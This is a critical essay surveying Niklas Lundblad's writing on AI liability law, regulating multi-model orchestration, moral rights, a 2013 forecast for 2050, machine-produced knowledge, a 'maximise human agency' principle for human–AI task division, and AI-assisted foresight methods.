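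Several of the 2025 essays deal with law. *The varieties of AI-liability*, from May, concerns who pays when an AI system causes harm. One of its subjects is "a CDA 230 for AI", a counterpart to Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from civil claims over what their users post. Meta, for example, is generally not liable if a user incites violence on one of its platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*. The protection is based on the idea that a user supplies the content and the platform only carries it. A chatbot produces content itself, so attempts to hold xAI liable for sexually explicit images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent depend on how courts read the section.

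A shield for AI would therefore have to protect a company from claims about its own product's output. The argument for one is that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be asked, and that the threat of unlimited damages could keep small companies out of the market. But if the company is immune, someone harmed by a chatbot's answer may have nobody to sue, whereas the victim of a post on an immune platform can still sue the user who wrote it. Compulsory insurance could compensate people harmed by AI, much as Sweden's motor insurance pays injured people without first settling who was at fault. However, insurers price motor insurance using decades of road accidents, and they have no comparable record for AI.

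*Regulating orchestration*, from June 2025, is about systems in which several AI models and tools work together on a task. Its subtitle proposes "abandoning the ontology of 'models'", an ontology being an account of what the basic things are. Rules that test each model separately can miss how errors add up across a system. If one model reads a loan application, another scores it and a third writes the decision, each may be right 95 per cent of the time, but the whole chain is right only 86 per cent of the time, assuming that their errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. Regulating the chain instead is difficult because a bank can rearrange it every week, whereas a model has an owner and a release date. A regulator would have to decide which arrangement it had approved, and whether the bank or the model's developer should answer for a mistake.

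Six days later Lundblad returned to his theory of the noise society, in which the quantity of data protects most people from being watched. *AI in the noise society* extends the idea from surveillance to culture, authors and schools of thought. He wants more attention to moral rights, the part of copyright law that protects an author's name and the integrity of a work rather than the income from it. Swedish law gives these rights to authors generally, while American federal law gives them only to some visual artists. They are hard to apply to a language model, which is trained on the work of thousands of authors and may not copy any of them closely enough for a court to decide who should have been credited.

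### A forecast for 2050

Lundblad was making long-range forecasts well before he started the newsletter. In June 2013 Timbro, the think tank that had published *Technotopias*, brought out three short essays about the year 2050 as *tre tänkare, tre avgörande trender* ("three thinkers, three decisive trends"), by Ludvigsson, Lundblad and Iwarson (2013). The collection was part of a series called *Trendspaning – Världen2050* ("Trendspotting – The World 2050"). Torbjörn Iwarson wrote about energy, Maria Ludvigsson about growth, and Lundblad, in the last chapter, about technology. According to a footnote, the opinions in his chapter are not those of his employer, then Google, or of any other people, organisations or artificial intelligences. According to his biography in the collection, he sat on the Swedish government's IT council from 2007 to 2010.

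Lundblad looked for a single tendency behind new technologies rather than predicting one invention at a time, since other writers were already explaining how 3D printers or sensors would "change everything". He found it in the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in 1954 that technology makes the world available for use. A forest becomes timber only once somebody has invented the saw. Similarly, satellite positioning makes a person's location available, and sensors do the same for their pulse and sleep. Lundblad thought Heidegger was not making a moral judgment, though many critics of technology had concluded from his work that timber is a degraded forest.

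In Lundblad's view, technology now makes data available, and people can program it. He adapted a slogan of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written in 2011 that software was eating the world. The example in the news then was Amazon, which was growing fast while the American bookshop chain Borders collapsed. Lundblad described both companies as algorithms for selling books, and thought Amazon's worked better on a large scale. Independent bookshops survived, he thought, because they used a different algorithm, in which the place and the people who met there mattered. But this reasoning can explain any outcome. If the independents had closed, he could have said that Amazon's algorithm was better than theirs too. He conceded that the comparison with algorithms was only an analogy, but found it useful.

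He then applied it to people. He wrote that medicine, law, economics and administration were already a kind of software that ran in human heads, and that this could change quickly. He imagined a hundred times as many doctors per patient, with 99 of every 100 being software that watched for patterns of disease around the world. Here he gave up his 2004 claim that interpretation would stay expensive. He did not discuss what that would mean for the noise society, or what a government might do with 99 software readers for every officer.

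He expected AI to "explode" by 2050, but quietly. Researchers were producing programs that excelled at single tasks, such as playing chess or driving, but found it much harder to connect different kinds of knowledge. The explosion has not been quiet, and language models have since made those connections. The same system can discuss a contract, a diagnosis and a tax return.

Lundblad considered and rejected the idea that an economy made entirely of software could be programmed. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Lundblad thought better software would not change that, because the complexity of connected societies was growing faster than anyone's ability to program them. He wanted to leave room for spontaneous organisation, and warned that societies would otherwise lock themselves into fragile solutions that later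 developments would sweep away.

He cited the same growth in complexity to argue against the investor Peter Thiel and the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that innovation had slowed. By his estimate, the amount of stored information doubled at least every 18 months. After six years a search engine would therefore have 16 times as much material to search, and its engineers would have to invent a great deal that users would never notice, just to keep the results as good as before. He also objected to measuring progress by the flight time from New York to Paris. He compared this to measuring the speed of evolution in a single species while new ones were appearing everywhere.

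The search example partly supports the people he was arguing with. Their complaint was about results, and if engineers must work ever harder to keep results the same, users have a reason to call that stagnation. His conclusion that the cost of luddism, or resistance to new technology, "is rising exponentially" has a similar problem. If complexity is growing faster than people can adapt, new technology adds to the difficulty as well as helping people deal with it, and he gave no figures to show that the help is greater.

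### Knowing without understanding

By 2022 complexity had become his main theme. In his essay "Nature loves to hide", Lundblad argued that the dream of technology making the world more rational was collapsing, because technology was becoming indistinguishable from nature. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, summarises the argument of what is probably the same essay: digitalisation promised simplicity but seems to produce ever more complex systems, and technology appears to hide the world as well as reveal it. In 2013 he had emphasised how technology reveals the world.

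Lundblad developed the argument in *The social design of cognition*, published in Unpredictable Patterns at Easter 2026. Most discussion of AI, he writes, is about substitution, in which a machine does some thinking that a person used to do. He believes that the nature of thinking changes as well. He calls what changes "cognition", a term he much prefers to "intelligence".

One change is that people will know things that nobody can explain. Most people cannot explain how their fridge works, but somebody can, and the others could learn. Lundblad argues that with some technologies, the number of people who understand them shrinks to zero, although everyone can go on using them. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, an idea that goes back to Plato. Lundblad thinks that if nobody understands a result, people will have to accept it on the grounds that a machine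 produced it. He compares this to illumination, the medieval doctrine that human reasoning needs light from God to reach knowledge. Thomas Aquinas suggested that people could reason without this light, at least in its direct form. In Lundblad's version, the light comes from the machine, and people reason from truths that they have to take as given.

This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can test a result without understanding how anyone arrived at it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, relying on its effects on their patients, before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Likewise, if an AI system predicts that a molecule will kill a certain bacterium, a laboratory can test the prediction, whereas a medieval theologian had no such test for divine light. The comparison works better where testing is slow or impossible, for example when a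 model recommends a pensions policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear.

Another change is that thinking becomes more "liquid", meaning that it moves easily from one form to another. Lundblad gives the example of NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into podcasts, mind maps and presentations. He also cites the composer Sergei Rachmaninov, who based a symphonic poem on a black-and-white reproduction of Arnold Böcklin's painting *Isle of the Dead*. Every such transformation follows some scheme, and Lundblad suspects that AI models learn theirs from their training data. He expects designing these schemes to become a creative skill. A work might then be more like a seed for many authors' own versions, as already happens in fan fiction.

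He accepts that artists get more latitude than software but says the principle is the same. The standards for judging the results are nearly opposite, though. Rachmaninov's piece is worth hearing because he added so much that was not in the painting, whereas a podcast made from a research paper is useful only if it adds very little. If the podcast leaves out the paper's reservations, someone who only listens to it will not know they exist.

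### Weil's principle

Lundblad's practical proposal is about configuration, his term for how a task is divided among people and AI agents. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. He thinks new configurations could deal with problems too small or too slow for human attention, such as tiny energy losses in a network or the gradual decay of infrastructure. But people could also use AI to avoid thinking as much as possible. To guide the choice, he offers a rule named after the French philosopher Simone Weil: "Cognition should be configured so as to maximize human agency." He intends the rule for organisations that adopt AI and governments that regulate it.

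The rule requires more than a "human in the loop", which an organisation can satisfy by having a person present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official must approve 300 benefit decisions a day drafted by an AI system. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day she has 90 seconds for each, so she will mostly click "approve". If the system instead settles 270 clear cases by itself, she has 15 minutes for each of the remaining 30. Lundblad's principle seems to favour this second arrangement, because she has time to actually decide the cases she reviews, even though she no longer sees most of them.

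The 270 other applicants might disagree, since no human has looked at their cases. Lundblad admits in a footnote that the principle does not settle whether individual or collective agency counts, or over what period. For instance, a tool that does a trainee's work may let her achieve more this year but leave her less able to work without it in ten years. He left these questions open deliberately, because he thinks arguing about them is a good way to start designing such systems. The principle works well as a way of starting a discussion, but it is incomplete as a basis for regulation, because a regulator cannot order a company to maximise agency before anyone has decided whose agency counts and over what period.

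"Maximize" is also a stronger word than he seems to need, since he goes on to describe the task as solving problems, advancing knowledge and lifting people out of poverty "while preserving human agency". An AI system that saved many patients but left doctors with slightly less to decide might well preserve enough agency, but it would not maximise it. Weil is also an awkward thinker to cite in support. She valued attention, which she described as a kind of receptive waiting, and someone can pay close attention to a decision without having any power over it.

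At DeepMind, Lundblad wanted rules to target harm. The principle goes further, because a rule about how people and machines divide up their thinking would apply to a system's design before the system had hurt anyone. He now calls for "a new politics of how we think together", and suspects that society will have to resist some of these changes and learn to live with others.

### Foresight

Some of Lundblad's recent work is about foresight, the structured study of possible futures. He wrote *The Future Habit* with David Skelton, a former technology executive who has built foresight teams and worked on regulation. The hardback costs £20 and is published by Biteback Publishing, which by March 2026 was calling it Lundblad's "second major book". That count must leave some out, since the 2013 Timbro biography already credited him with three books on the information society, and he has also written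 one on the philosophy of questions.

He is a senior fellow in the Tech Policy Program at CEPA, where he published his revised views on privacy. In June 2025 he was a guest on a podcast about how AI can accelerate science and its own adoption. The podcast is listed on the page *Niklas Lundblad* from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. Adoption was also a theme of his DeepMind interview.

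He presented his ideas about foresight on 27 April 2026 in an online talk for Bell Labs, Nokia's research organisation. In the abstract, he describes AI as above all a technology that augments learning, including learning about the future. He recommends using it to update four older methods: scenario planning, predictions, premortems and narrative futures.

A hospital considering buying an AI system to read X-rays could use all of these methods. For scenario planning, its managers would describe several futures, perhaps one with too few radiologists and another with much stricter rules, and check whether the purchase makes sense in each. They might predict with 80 per cent confidence that the regulator will approve the system by December. In a premortem, they would imagine that the project has failed and write down why. They could also write a narrative future, such as a short story about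 a nurse's working day in 2035.

Lundblad argues that AI can make foresight both more accessible and more useful. The first claim is easy to believe, because a language model can draft a dozen scenarios in minutes for a hospital that could never afford consultants. It is harder to establish that the scenarios are useful, because they may well be a dozen versions of the same conventional future, and fluent writing can make a weak scenario persuasive.

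Of the four methods, only predictions have a simple scoring method. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The hospital's prediction would score 0.04 if the approval came in time and 0.64 if it did not. Over many predictions, the managers would learn whether they tend to be too confident. Lundblad's own forecast for 2050 includes no probabilities, so nobody can score it this way.
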